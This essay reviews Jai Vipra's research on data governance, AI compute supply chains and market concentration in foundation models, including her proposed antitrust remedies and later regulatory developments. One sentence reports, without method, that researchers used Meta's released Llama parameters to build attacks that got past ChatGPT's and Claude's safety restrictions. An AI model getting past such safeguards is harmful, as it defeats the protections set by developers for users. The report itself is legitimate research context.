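# Jai Vipra on compute concentration and market power in AI

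## Jai Vipra's route from data governance in India to AI compute

Jai Vipra is an AI policy researcher and a doctoral student at Cornell University. She studies who controls the inputs to artificial intelligence, and what that control lets them do to competitors and to countries that own few of those inputs. Since 2023 she has written mostly about compute, the computing power that companies use to train and run AI models, or the stack of chips, software and data centres that supplies it. Her best-known texts are "Computational Power and AI", a 2023 report with Sarah Myers West for the AI Now Institute, and a series of papers with the economist Anton Korinek on whether the market for AI models tends towards monopoly. She has also studied public compute, the computing power that governments fund or provide for public purposes.

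Before 2023 her subject was mostly data: who collects it, who profits from it and which laws could change that.

### Career

Vipra has a Master of Public Policy from the University of Oxford. She seems to have worked in technology policy since about 2017, based on the six years of experience listed in *Jai Vipra*, a profile from her time at the AI Now Institute. She started in India, where she worked first at the National Institute of Public Finance and Policy, a research institute in New Delhi, and at IT for Change, a non-profit in Bengaluru, according to an author page from a few years earlier, also titled *Jai Vipra*. Her subjects there included financial technology, cryptocurrency, digital trade and data commons (pools of data that a group holds jointly). She then joined the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, a legal think tank in New Delhi, where she was a senior resident fellow by February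 2022.

Vipra's research then turned towards AI companies. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's page on Vipra lists two further employers, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Britain, and the AI Now Institute in New York, which studies the power of technology companies. AI Now published Vipra's comment submission on computational power in June 2023 and her report with West that September. In May 2024 she was a fellow in the CyberBRICS programme at the Fundação Getulio Vargas law school in Rio de Janeiro. By the end of that year she had joined Cornell's Department of Science and Technology Studies, where, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, she researches semiconductor supply chains, the sequence of firms that design, make and assemble chips.

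### Writing before 2023

In 2019 Facebook announced Libra, a digital currency for the billions of people who used Facebook and Instagram. The reception was hostile. Roberts (2026) recalls in *Facebook's first crypto push set off a firestorm* that members of the US House of Representatives harshly questioned Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive. Vipra criticized the plan in a June 2019 article for the online magazine Bot Populi, subtitled "Everything That Should Concern Us About Facebook's New Cryptocurrency".

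Two years later, Vipra (2021) returned to Libra in *Big Tech and the Global Economy*, a primer for the activist think tank Focus on the Global South. She judged that the project had not succeeded so far and had put regulators on alert. She worried about the advantages technology companies have when they enter finance. They already hold detailed customer records, which grow with every new borrower, and they have the money to expand quickly. She quoted the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, on the risk that a few such firms would dominate some financial services and make them less diverse.

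If the records are the source of the advantage, it matters who owns them. In *Economic Rights Over Data*, Singh and Vipra (2019) argued that privacy law cannot settle this, because it protects individuals while the valuable data is often aggregated or anonymised. In her primer, Vipra uses the ride-hailing company Uber as an example. Data on one passenger's trip is worth almost nothing, but data on all the trips in a city shows a lot about that city's economy. No passenger has a claim to the combined data, so Uber keeps it. Singh and Vipra wanted to give the primary economic rights to communities: a nation, a city or a village, or a group of workers, traders or producers who contribute data to a platform.

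The obvious difficulty is that these communities overlap. A driver's trips through Delhi have a connection to the city, to the drivers as a group and to India, and somebody has to decide who gets paid when the three disagree. The second half of the argument does not depend on the answer. Singh and Vipra warned that free trade agreements, and a deal on e-commerce then under discussion among members of the World Trade Organization, would lock in ownership by the collectors through a doctrine of free global data flows. In the primer Vipra spelled out the mechanism: a government that has promised never to require companies to keep data, or a copy of it, inside its borders cannot effectively enforce rules on sharing that data. She also caught Microsoft in an awkward position. While bidding for the US business of the video app TikTok in 2020, the company promised not to transfer Americans' data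 abroad, and Vipra took this to disprove the industry's line that free flows are essential to technological development. (It proves a bit less than that. One firm found the restriction a price worth paying for one acquisition.)

The primer also contains her fullest account of how a digital company becomes hard to dislodge. More data improves the company's algorithms, better algorithms attract more users and advertisers, and those users generate more data. The company also benefits from network effects, where a service gets better for each user as others join, and switching costs, the losses a user takes by leaving. A seller who leaves the largest marketplace for a smaller one loses most of her buyers unless they move too. As evidence of the resulting concentration, Vipra cited United Nations figures showing that Google and Facebook took 65% of the world's spending on digital advertising,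 and that American firms made up 68% of the market value of the 70 largest digital platforms, with Chinese firms at 22%.

Some of the primer's own numbers are evidence against a strong reading of the loop. In India Amazon had about 31% of e-commerce, behind the 38% of Walmart's Flipkart and its sister sites. In Australia it had 3%, and it was closing its Chinese marketplace after years of negligible share. Amazon's huge store of American shopping data evidently wasn't enough to win those markets by itself. Vipra's account of Amazon abroad is largely about money. The company sold at a discount and absorbed the losses while it built market share. Her explanation therefore depends a good deal on the ability to spend for years before earning anything, as well as on data.

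Her pages on the cloud come closest to the later work. Cloud providers rent out computing power from their data centres, so an online shop can add servers for the holiday season and give them up in January. Vipra granted that this makes the whole economy more efficient. But many companies used to own their servers, and now a few providers own them and lease them out. To show what an owner can do with that position, she described a case Reuters had reported in 2011. Amazon reportedly tracked how quickly its start-up customers' use of its servers was growing and used the pattern to choose which of them to invest in. It could do this without opening their files, and no other investor could see the same information. She asked whether large technology companies that buy into start-ups are neutralising future rivals, profiting from private information, or favouring their own investments on platforms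 that everyone else also needs. She left all of this for further investigation.

Vipra thought one such investment, Facebook's stake in the Indian telecoms company Reliance Jio, could lead to vertical integration, in which one firm controls several stages of production. A coffee chain that owns the plantation, the roastery and the cafés is vertically integrated. It may sell cheaper coffee, but it can also refuse to supply beans to competing cafés. The strictest remedy is structural separation, a rule that bars one firm from operating at two specified stages. The primer cites Indian e-commerce regulations that prohibit the same company from owning both an online marketplace and the sellers on it. Vipra thought governments had neglected two other options. One was mandatory data sharing through neutral intermediaries, modelled on British rules that make large banks share a customer's data at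 the customer's request. The other was public ownership of digital infrastructure, as in the Indian state of Kerala, where the government planned to lay the fibre-optic network itself and let internet providers supply services over it.

Vipra also examined who does which work. Amazon had a scheme in India that turned small neighbourhood shops into delivery points, and she thought it would make such shops "mere appendages of digital giants". She thought whole countries risked the same position. Developing economies, including India, supplied data and did low-paid jobs such as data cleaning, while American and Chinese companies sold the finished products.

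At the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, Vipra turned to policing. The centre's working paper *The Use of Facial Recognition Technology for Policing in Delhi* is from August 2021, and BloombergQuint named her as its author. She laid population figures over a map of police station jurisdictions and treated those with few residents as heavily policed, since they have more stations per person. The least populous fifth consisted of 34 jurisdictions with fewer than 46,000 people each. She excluded 14 that had few civilian residents or housed important government or diplomatic buildings. In nearly half of the remaining 20, the estimated Muslim share of the population was above the city's average of 12.86%. She argued that facial recognition misidentifies people and that more of its mistakes will fall on those the police already watch most, so its use in Delhi would almost inevitably harm Muslims more.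 She asked the police to stop using it until the public and its representatives had examined the problem.

The map only weakly supports so firm a conclusion. Nearly half of 20 is about nine places, and the number means little without knowing how many of the lightly policed areas also exceed the city average. Vipra did say that she was not claiming the police had placed stations in order to target Muslims, and that her data on surveillance cameras was too incomplete to show bias. Her argument rests more on the history of biased policing in Delhi, which she invoked explicitly, than on the geography.

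In February 2022, Vipra and her Vidhi colleague Ameen Jauhar followed up with a legal analysis in JURIST, *Addressing Constitutional Challenges in Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, which discussed a petition against police use of the technology in the state of Telangana. India's Supreme Court allows the state to intrude on privacy only with a basis in law, a legitimate aim and proportionate means, and no statute governed these systems. Vipra and Jauhar also raised a problem that the petitioner had missed. Indian evidence law treated electronic records as substitutes for paper documents, and nobody had worked out how much weight a face match should carry as evidence.

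### What carried over

Vipra's writing on markets shows little visible influence from the policing work, but her concern with trade rules lasted. In 2025 she, Daniel Rangel and Lori Wallach published *The Digital Trade Data Heist*, which IT for Change has cited. The paper repeats the 2019 warning that trade agreements limiting the regulation of data transfer and storage could undercut data governance.

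Her interest in countries that do the low-value work in supply chains moved from data to chips. In a 2025 essay for the Indian news site Scroll about India's semiconductor plans, she described a supply chain in which American firms dominate design, Taiwan's TSMC leads manufacturing with machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and assembly, which needs less capital, often goes to the Global South. She asked which of this work governments recognise as skilled, and how that relates to who captures the value.

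Vipra also kept the word "enclosure". In the primer, Uber "encloses" the data of a city's travellers. In *AI automation is enclosure*, Vipra (2024) argued that AI companies likewise exploit gaps in the law to enclose people's economically useful intellectual capacity without asking or paying. For the sake of argument, she accepted the companies' predictions of mass automation. She adapted a remedy from Thomas Paine, the eighteenth-century radical who wanted landowners to compensate everyone else for the enclosure of land. Her version is a tax on data that would help pay for a universal basic income. It recognisably derives from the community rights of 2019, but offers people money instead of ownership.

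Vipra's view of the scarce input did change. In 2021 she wrote that the technology itself was often open to anyone and that digital companies drew their value from data; her glossary explained machine learning without mentioning chips. Three years later, in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, she called computational infrastructure one of the most important constraints on AI development and the market for chips extraordinarily concentrated. This matters for policy because remedies designed for data do not transfer neatly to compute. A regulator can order a company to share a copy of its data while the company keeps the original, but a data centre cannot be copied that way.

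### Terms that the later work relies on

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many uses, such as a chatbot, a translation service or a tool for writing software. A frontier model is one of the most capable foundation models at a given date. Training builds the model, and inference is running it to produce an answer. Training is a large cost that comes before the model is first used, while inference adds a cost with every use.

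Costs like these create economies of scale, which means that the average cost per unit falls as a firm produces more. Suppose a newspaper spends 10,000 dollars on writing and typesetting an issue and one dollar on printing each copy. The average cost per copy is 11 dollars if it prints 1,000 copies but 1.10 dollars if it prints 100,000, because the 10,000 dollars is spread over more copies. Economies of scope are savings from making several products in one firm instead of in separate firms, as when a bakery uses the same oven for bread in the morning and cakes in the afternoon.

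A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply at lower total cost than several firms could. Water supply is the usual example, since a second company would have to lay a second set of pipes down the same street. In the notation above, one firm spends F + cq to serve everybody, while two firms that split the customers together spend 2F + cq. The comparison holds only if customers would be equally happy with either firm's product. Two newspapers also pay for two newsrooms, but readers may well want both papers, in which case the second F pays for something they value.

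Economists call a market contestable if new firms can enter it easily enough to constrain those already there, so even a firm with no rivals may have to behave as though it had some. The only food truck at a beach cannot charge much above its costs if another truck can drive up, undercut it and leave when the price falls. The strength of that threat depends on how much of the newcomer's spending is sunk, meaning it can't be recovered if the venture fails. A food truck's owner can move it to another beach, but a water company's buried pipes are worth very little if its customers leave.

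## 2023: who controls the compute that AI depends on

Sunk costs recur throughout the supply chain for AI compute, most obviously in chip factories. In 2023 Vipra and Sarah Myers West studied which firms controlled each stage of that chain and what that control allowed them to do.

The work began when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces competition and consumer protection law, requested comments on cloud providers. The FTC worried that complicated prices and the design of services made it hard for customers to leave. Vipra and Myers West (2023) responded on 21 June in *Comments on the Business Practices of Cloud Computing Providers*, arguing that concentration in the cloud and concentration in AI reinforce each other. They asked the agency to explore structural remedies against the largest cloud companies and their AI models, act against restrictive licences and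 bundling, and clarify whether cloud providers may train models on their customers' data. On 27 September, they extended the argument to chips and chip factories in *Computational Power and AI*.

Vipra turned to compute after years of writing about data. A week later, AI Now Institute's *Trust busters come for AI's building blocks* quoted Vipra's reason: "Right now, compute seems like a more concrete input to regulate." Regulators struggle to see how AI companies use data, but they can count chips, which were in short supply in 2023.

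### The supply chain in 2023

The chip supply chain starts with ASML, which has a monopoly on the lithography machines that use light to print the circuit patterns of the most advanced chips on silicon. This monopoly also gives governments leverage. By 2023, ASML needed Dutch government approval to repair certain machines in China.

TSMC made most of the chips at the leading node, the most advanced generation, and took roughly 70 to 80% of the revenue from them. Samsung and Intel were about a year behind. Vipra and Myers West described TSMC as the only firm capable of making 3-nanometre chips, although a few pages earlier they had mentioned that Samsung made them too. A new plant cost around $7 billion in 2017 and more than $20 billion by 2023. They cited older estimates that fabrication costs were growing at 11% a year and chip design costs at 24%, while the semiconductor market grew at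 7%. Over ten years at those rates, fabrication costs would nearly triple and design costs would grow more than eightfold, while the market would only double. They warned that costs might soon be too high for even a natural monopoly to recover.

TSMC made the high-end chips of both Nvidia and its rival AMD, so a customer who switched from one to the other still depended on the same factories. TSMC was building a plant in Arizona, with American subsidies on offer, but this would not fully end the dependence on Taiwan because the company planned to send the chips back there for packaging.

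Nvidia designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that suit AI because they do many similar calculations at once. A server with eight of its H100 chips cost about $300,000 to $400,000. Customers queued for the H100 even though the AI company MosaicML measured it training models about 2.3 times faster than its predecessor, not nine times faster as Nvidia advertised.

Part of the reason is CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Developers had spent years building libraries on top of CUDA, and moving to another chip meant giving those up or finding substitutes. AMD had a chip that supposedly beat an older Nvidia chip on many measures, but AMD's software lagged well behind Nvidia's. Vipra and Myers West expected switching costs to be at least moderately high, though they noted that Meta had developed PyTorch, a programming framework that runs on many kinds of chips, and that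 MosaicML was getting AMD's hardware close to Nvidia's performance.

Cloud providers are the last link in the chain. In early 2023 Amazon had 32% of the cloud market, Microsoft 23% and Google 10%. These shares are only a rough guide to who held the AI chips, because they cover all cloud computing, including a lot of web hosting and office software. The number of suitable data centres may be more informative. Only about 325 to 1,400 of the world's 10,000 to 30,000 data centres could host an AI supercomputer, a cluster of many chips that work together.

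### How scarcity became power

AI compute was scarce in 2023, and sellers chose their buyers rather than relying on price alone. Cloud providers gave the leading labs deep discounts and often took equity or exclusive rights in return, sometimes before the lab had launched a product.

OpenAI accepted a $10 billion investment from Microsoft because it needed compute. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, became OpenAI's exclusive provider for training and inference, and Microsoft got the exclusive right to sell access to OpenAI's models to cloud customers. Google paid $300 million for 10% of Anthropic, another leading lab, and became its "preferred" cloud provider. Two days before the AI Now report came out, news broke that Amazon would take a stake in Anthropic worth up to $4 billion, so the report says that Google is, "or was", Anthropic's preferred partner.

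Nvidia, further up the supply chain, did something similar. The largest cloud providers were designing their own chips, so Nvidia had reason to want other customers. It gave CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency-mining firm, early access to H100s and invested $100 million in it. CoreWeave then borrowed $2.3 billion with its Nvidia chips as collateral. Microsoft, which was short of GPUs, signed a deal potentially worth billions of dollars to rent CoreWeave's. Nvidia also leased servers inside the data centres of Microsoft, Google and Oracle and rented them out at a premium under its own brand.

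These cases are convincing evidence that a supplier could decide who got to compete, but weaker evidence that suppliers abused that power. Vipra and Myers West argued that cloud providers had an incentive to keep scarce chips for their own models or for companies they had invested in, and they reported that some start-ups chose Oracle because it didn't compete with them. This suggests that start-ups feared relying on a competitor, but it doesn't show that a cloud provider withheld computing power from a rival. CoreWeave is evidence both of Nvidia's power and of new competition, since Nvidia used its dominance in chips to create a new competitor in the cloud.

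### Smaller models, better algorithms, new hardware

A compute shortage might end by itself if developers learned to do more with less compute. Vipra and Myers West considered the main ways this could happen and doubted all of them.

OpenAI estimated that better algorithms had cut the compute needed to train a model of the same quality by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2020, whereas the historical trend in chip improvement alone would have given a factor of 11. But the largest companies were already competing on efficiency, and Nvidia was buying firms that specialised in it. If every company gets the same saving and spends it on a bigger model, the one with the most chips is still ahead. Later data fits this. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts growth in the training compute of the most notable models at 4.1 times a year since 2010, doubling roughly every six months even as algorithms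 improved.

Smaller models looked promising for a few months in 2023. Researchers at Stanford had trained one, Alpaca, on ChatGPT's answers, and it seemed to come close to the original. Then other researchers found that such imitators picked up the larger model's style but not most of its ability. This part of the report is now the most outdated, because in January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released small models trained on the outputs of its large reasoning model, and they were much better at mathematics than earlier models of their size. This method still requires someone to build the large model first, so it helps companies that want a cheap, capable model more than it helps those trying to lead.

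Quantum computers and brain-inspired chips were far from commercial use, and Vipra and Myers West thought the firms already dominant in compute would probably own them. Another idea was to spread training over many ordinary devices, but each device's limited memory and the overhead of sending results back and forth made it difficult.

They also had a deeper reason for doubt, taken from the computer scientist Sara Hooker. In what she calls the "hardware lottery", a research idea wins because it suits existing chips and software, whether or not it is the best idea. Neural networks, the technique behind today's AI, languished for decades until suitable hardware arrived. Hooker predicted that as chips become more specialised, ideas that don't suit them will become more expensive to pursue.

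Vipra and Myers West also argued that companies that have spent heavily on data centres have a motive to keep AI research dependent on them, because they profit when AI needs data centres. Myers West has kept making this argument, for instance in AI Now Institute's *What if tech execs don't really need all these data centers*, where she says that cloud companies' dominance of the leading labs helps explain the industry's commitment to scale. The motive is real, but it is hard to tell its effect apart from a simpler explanation, that larger models kept working better, which the June comment cites research to support.

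### The remedies

Three of the report's seven antitrust proposals are structural separations. The first would keep cloud providers out of chip design. Vipra and Myers West wanted to prevent lock-in, since a customer who builds around Amazon's or Google's own chip may find it expensive to move the work elsewhere. The second, aimed most obviously at CUDA, would separate compute hardware from compute software or require each to work with competitors' products. The third would separate the cloud from AI model development, so that a cloud provider has no model of its own to favour. They also expected this separation to make it clearer which company was responsible for a model's safety and data.

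The fourth proposal is a duty not to discriminate, like the old rule that railways must carry every shipper's freight on equal terms. It would apply to the cloud and other key points in the chain, and would leave ownership unchanged. The fifth is for authorities to scrutinise acquisitions of AI companies by large technology firms and by Nvidia before they go through. Authorities had a precedent in Nvidia's planned purchase of the chip designer Arm, which Nvidia abandoned in 2022 after the FTC intervened. The sixth is ordinary enforcement against conduct such as bundling hardware with software by default or writing restrictive licences.

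The last would extend the rules for online marketplaces to AI. Amazon's Bedrock service sells access to models from Anthropic and others alongside Amazon's own. This resembles the problem Vipra had described in Indian e-commerce, where a marketplace's owner also competes with its sellers.

Vipra and Myers West's report on chips also covers data minimisation, the principle that a company should collect only the data it strictly needs. Exclusive data becomes more valuable as developers use up what is freely available, and the big cloud companies hold a great deal of it in email, documents and video. Vipra and Myers West wanted to ban the use of consumers' data from other services to train AI models. But they also observed that companies unable to outspend their rivals on compute will try to compete with better data. A strict rule for everyone could therefore close off one of the few routes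 open to smaller firms.

They also favoured a ban on noncompete clauses, which stop employees from joining a rival, because few engineers know how to get the most out of scarce chips. The FTC adopted such a ban in April 2024. A federal court in Texas struck it down that August, before it took effect, and the agency dropped its appeal in September 2025. The ban's defeat probably mattered less for AI than for other industries, because California, where most of the large American labs are based, already refuses to enforce these clauses.

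### Would separation raise costs?

The main objection to separation is that integrated firms can charge less. Suppose an hour of computing costs 20 cents to supply, and customers of an AI model buy 100 − p hours when the price is p cents an hour. A single firm that owns both the servers and the model maximizes its profit by charging 60 cents, which sells 40 hours and earns 1,600 cents. If the firm is split in two, the server company does best by charging the model company 60 cents. The model company then adds its own margin and charges customers 80 cents, so sales fall to 20 hours and the two firms' combined profit falls to 1,200 cents.

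Integration can also give AI developers computing power they could not afford alone, as Microsoft's money did for OpenAI. A cloud company barred from owning AI models would have had less reason to provide that money. In the same FTC proceeding, Albrecht and Manne (2023), in *Response of the International Center for Law & Economics*, took a much more favorable view of the industry and credited its transformation to innovation, competition and demand.

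The arithmetic depends on both halves of the split firm being monopolists, though. If several server companies compete, the wholesale price falls towards 20 cents, the model company charges 60, and separation costs customers nothing. The example also leaves out an integrated owner's ability to refuse to serve a rival model company at all. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *Comment Submitted in Response to the FTC's Request for Information* (2023) starts from this side of the question, with how much room a market leaves for new and independent businesses. On funding, CoreWeave's loan suggests that data centres can attract money from ordinary lenders, although it needed Nvidia's chips and blessing first.

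### Chips, clouds and deals after the report

Nvidia is far larger than it was in 2023. Xinhua (November 2026), in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres, and net income of $65.3 billion. These figures don't measure market share, but a company that keeps 56 cents of every dollar of sales as profit does not seem to face much pressure to lower its prices. They also make the old 7% growth rate for the chip market look very dated, along with the worry that nobody could recover the cost of a new plant.

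Nvidia now has rivals. Anthropic announced in October 2025 that it would use up to a million of Google's chips, and in the same month Amazon opened a cluster for Anthropic with nearly half a million of its own chips. This complicates the first proposal, because two of Nvidia's most serious competitors are cloud providers that design chips, the combination Vipra and Myers West wanted to forbid. A separation rule in 2023 might have spared some customers from lock-in at Google or Amazon but left them more dependent on Nvidia.

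Huawei competes from outside the American supply chain. DeepSeek already serves substantial live traffic on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (December 2026). Epoch AI found in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. Google and Amazon still depend on TSMC to manufacture their chips, so their success has done little to ease the bottleneck in chip manufacturing.

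The cloud market has changed less. The market research firm Synergy put Amazon's share at 29%, Microsoft's at 20% and Google's at 13% in the third quarter of 2025. Their combined share was 62%, down from 65% in early 2023. Google's share rose over that period, while Amazon's and Microsoft's fell.

The exclusive deals did not last. Microsoft gave up its exclusive hold on OpenAI's computing in January 2025, and that November OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. But the companies also formed more ties with each other. OpenAI committed to buy $250 billion of Azure services in October 2025. A month later Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which already had Google and Amazon as shareholders, and Anthropic promised to spend $30 billion on Azure. A lab with four powerful suppliers has more bargaining power than a lab with one, but it is less clear that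 anything improved for start-ups without such partners.

### What the authorities did

No authority has ordered any of the three separations. In the United States, FTC staff published a study of the Microsoft, Google and Amazon partnerships in January 2025. They found that the deals gave the cloud companies consultation and control rights and committed the labs to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud. The staff described risks to competition but did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. The Department of Justice came closer to a breakup when it asked a court to make Google sell its AI stakes in a case about internet search, but it dropped that request in March 2025. After the court ruled on remedies in September, the AI Now Institute complained that the court had failed to examine the broader AI market accurately.

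The fifth proposal, merger control, proved hard to apply to these deals. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided in 2024 that Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic did not qualify for a merger investigation, and reached the same decision in 2025 about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. A cloud company can evidently gain considerable influence over a lab without a deal that legally counts as a merger.

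Rules on conduct have got further. In July 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished a separate investigation of the cloud market, and DCD's *"Competition is not working well," says UK CMA concluding cloud market investigation* reported that Amazon and Microsoft would face further inquiries into their "strategic market status", which lets the regulator impose tailored rules on a company. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) would give Microsoft that status for its business software rather than its cloud services, with a final decision due by 13 February 2027. Ingham (2026), in *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal*, lists barriers to switching among the regulator's reasons and says it is also examining bundling and the treatment of rivals to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. This resembles the sixth proposal, applied to business software. On cloud,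 Computer Weekly's opinion piece *The UK cannot afford a box-ticking solution to cloud dominance* urged the CMA to secure enforceable commitments.

The European Union has come closest to the report's view of the cloud. Its Digital Markets Act puts special duties on large platforms it classes as "gatekeepers" between businesses and their customers. In June 2026 the European Commission took the preliminary view that Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds are gatekeepers, even though neither meets the law's thresholds for users and revenue (The News International, *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The Commission pointed to lock-in and high switching costs. According to TMTPost's *欧盟委员会初步认定AWS及Azure应被列为《数字市场法》守门人*, it also found that AI tools had become decisive in which cloud a business buys, and that the two companies were keeping much of the growth from AI inside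 their own ecosystems. Vipra and Myers West had made much the same points to the FTC three years earlier.

*EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) described a draft decision to finalise the designation of AWS and Azure as gatekeepers under the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) that month. The designation was delayed, and on 6 December *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026) still described it as upcoming. Once the Commission designates them, the two companies will have six months to comply.

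## 2023 to 2026: whether the market for AI models tends towards monopoly

A few firms could dominate the cloud while the AI models that run on it stayed competitive, so Vipra studied the market for models separately, with Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023), a working paper for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, while weaker models face plenty of competition. Vipra and Korinek published it in September 2023, the same month as the AI Now report, and rewrote it several times as the market changed.

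### Why one firm might be cheapest

OpenAI spent an estimated $100 million or more on training GPT-4, its best model at the time. Answering a question with a finished model costs very little. Vipra and Korinek did not calculate the average cost of a query, but the figures they quote allow a rough estimate. It assumes that training costs $100 million and that each query costs another $0.002, which is what OpenAI then charged for 1,000 tokens (word fragments) of ChatGPT's output. If the model answers 1 billion queries, the average cost is $0.102 per query, nearly all of it for training. If it answers 100 billion, the average falls to $0.003.

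If five firms with identical models share those 100 billion queries, each answers 20 billion at an average cost of $0.007 per query. This is more than twice the cost with a single firm, because each of the five has paid for the same training. These figures are rough because the price was for a cheaper model than GPT-4, and Vipra and Korinek could not tell whether it covered OpenAI's costs.

Economies of scope make q larger because the same model can do different tasks, such as planning a holiday and finding errors in computer code. A firm can therefore spread the cost of training one model over customers in many industries.

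Scarce inputs make it hard for new firms to enter the market. Microsoft reportedly spent $1.2 billion on a supercomputer for OpenAI. Vipra and Korinek thought that even a cost of this size would not stop rivals for long from reaching the performance of 2023 models, and that the real barrier was the cost of building still larger ones. The large technology companies held most of the useful private data. Newcomers had to hire engineers away from the leaders, usually at higher pay, and the leaders had stopped publishing how their models worked.

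These barriers are much lower for models behind the frontier. A smaller model needs fewer chips and can use older ones, and many more engineers know how to build one. Vipra and Korinek expected a few firms to set the price of the best models while the others competed for the remaining demand.

### The "no moat" memo

In a memo leaked in May 2023, a senior Google engineer had claimed the opposite, that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat" (a lasting protection against competitors) because small open-source models were catching up quickly.

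Vipra and Korinek replied that the competition described in the memo was among models behind the frontier, not among the most advanced ones. The memo's main example, Alpaca, had turned out to resemble ChatGPT mostly in style. But they accepted the memo's point that trade secrets might matter less than control of the products and developers around a model, so a company could protect itself through vertical integration even if everyone knew how its model worked.

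Later events supported the memo's claim about secrecy more than its claim about size. Many labs soon matched GPT-4, so OpenAI's secrets did not protect it for long. But those labs included Google, Meta and others with a great deal of money.

### Contestability and utility rules

The first part of the 2023 paper's two-part remedy is to keep the market contestable. Regulators cannot make training cheap, but they can stop incumbents from adding other barriers. Vipra and Korinek wanted regulators to review mergers and exclusive deals closely and to oversee early access to models, since OpenAI had let companies such as Duolingo and Morgan Stanley use GPT-4 before their competitors. They also suggested that authorities regularly collect data on AI companies' costs, because it is hard to prove without that data that a company is selling below cost to drive out rivals.

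The last resort was for authorities to split AI companies by function, as the United States had split the telephone company AT&T. One version would bar investors in frontier labs from investing in computing power or in products such as search. The most drastic version would stop companies that do certain kinds of AI research from using that research commercially.

The second part assumes that a few firms will dominate anyway. If customers can't easily leave, regulators have to secure some of the benefits competition would have given them. Vipra and Korinek proposed standards for safety, privacy and reliability, possibly enforced through licences, and a duty to serve similar customers on similar terms, as electricity companies must. They were less sure about price caps, because a regulator may not know a company's costs, which change quickly. They also took from banking the idea that the most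 important firms should hold a buffer against disaster, which for an AI company would be a required level of spending on safety research.

The two parts conflict. Complying with rules is largely a fixed cost, so it adds to F and favours firms that are already large. Vipra and Korinek acknowledged this and left antitrust authorities to compensate for it. It isn't obvious how they could, since they have no way to reduce a newcomer's costs.

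### Competition, concentration and safety

Competition may also make AI more dangerous. A lab that fears its rivals has reason to release models early and spend less on safety research, and governments can watch three labs more easily than thirty. Vipra and Korinek wrote that a monopoly held by a responsible developer would be preferable to breakneck competition towards AI that matches humans at all cognitive tasks. They also noted that after Meta released the parameters of its Llama model, researchers used them to develop attacks that also got past the safety restrictions of two other companies' chatbots, ChatGPT and Claude.

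But they thought concentration had dangers of its own. A monopolist earns more than competing firms would, and it could use the extra money to build powerful models sooner or to lobby its regulators. It could also use its buying power to get chips and staff on better terms.

The race argument has held up better than the one about monopoly profits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's stock market prospectus to mean that the company will not pace its frontier development alone and that most pacing measures must apply across the industry. Funding rapid progress did not require a monopoly. Anthropic had strong competitors, yet it raised $65 billion in one round in May 2026, according to Tully (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. The concern about capture does not depend on monopoly either, because a few rich firms can lobby together.

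### What changed in 2024

The market soon looked much less like a monopoly. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, a draft Korinek and Vipra presented in April 2024, still had OpenAI and Google well ahead. The two companies' best models scored about 90% on a broad test of knowledge, and the next lab's scored 81%. *AI monopolies*, the journal *Economic Policy*'s summary of the draft, warned that one or two providers could end up controlling a significant part of the whole economy.

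By November, 16 labs had passed the original GPT-4. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, described "fierce competition" and dropped the proposals for break-ups, price caps and licences for AI companies. They compared models using LMSYS, a leaderboard on which people see two models' answers to the same request and pick the better one. If one model leads another by Δ points, its chance of winning a comparison is

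1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)).

OpenAI's best model led Google's by 37 Elo points, so it would be expected to win only about 55.3% of head-to-head comparisons. Korinek and Vipra concluded that the leading models were close substitutes.

The scale may make models look more alike than they are. After seven updates, OpenAI's newest model was only 154 points ahead of the original GPT-4, which by the same formula means it would win 71% of their comparisons. Many everyday requests are probably too easy to separate a good model from a very good one. Notes on a talk Korinek gave that month, Markus' Academy's *AI Scaling Laws and Market Structure*, mention a related problem: Chinese models may have ranked higher because their developers had optimized them for chat.

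Prices are better evidence of competition. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating a given amount of output by 92% in under 20 months, and observers thought the leading labs were barely covering the cost of running their models. Korinek and Vipra compared this to Bertrand competition, in which firms selling the same thing undercut each other until the price equals the cost of producing one more unit.

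New firms were also entering the market. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and 17 months later its model Grok-2 was among the top three. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign of how contestable the market was for anyone "willing to spend the requisite amounts". Economists usually use "contestable" in a stronger sense, which also requires that a firm can leave the market without losing its investment. A food truck puts competitive pressure on its rivals because it can take its capital elsewhere, whereas xAI could not recover the cost of a training run if its model failed.

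### Why they still expected concentration

Bertrand competition can't last in a market with large fixed costs. In the earlier example, it would push the price down to c, or $0.002, and every firm would lose its $100 million. Korinek and Vipra thought AI might follow the digital platforms of the early 2000s, where years of losses ended in a shake-out and the survivors charged monopoly prices. They saw early signs of a shake-out in AI in 2024. Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai.

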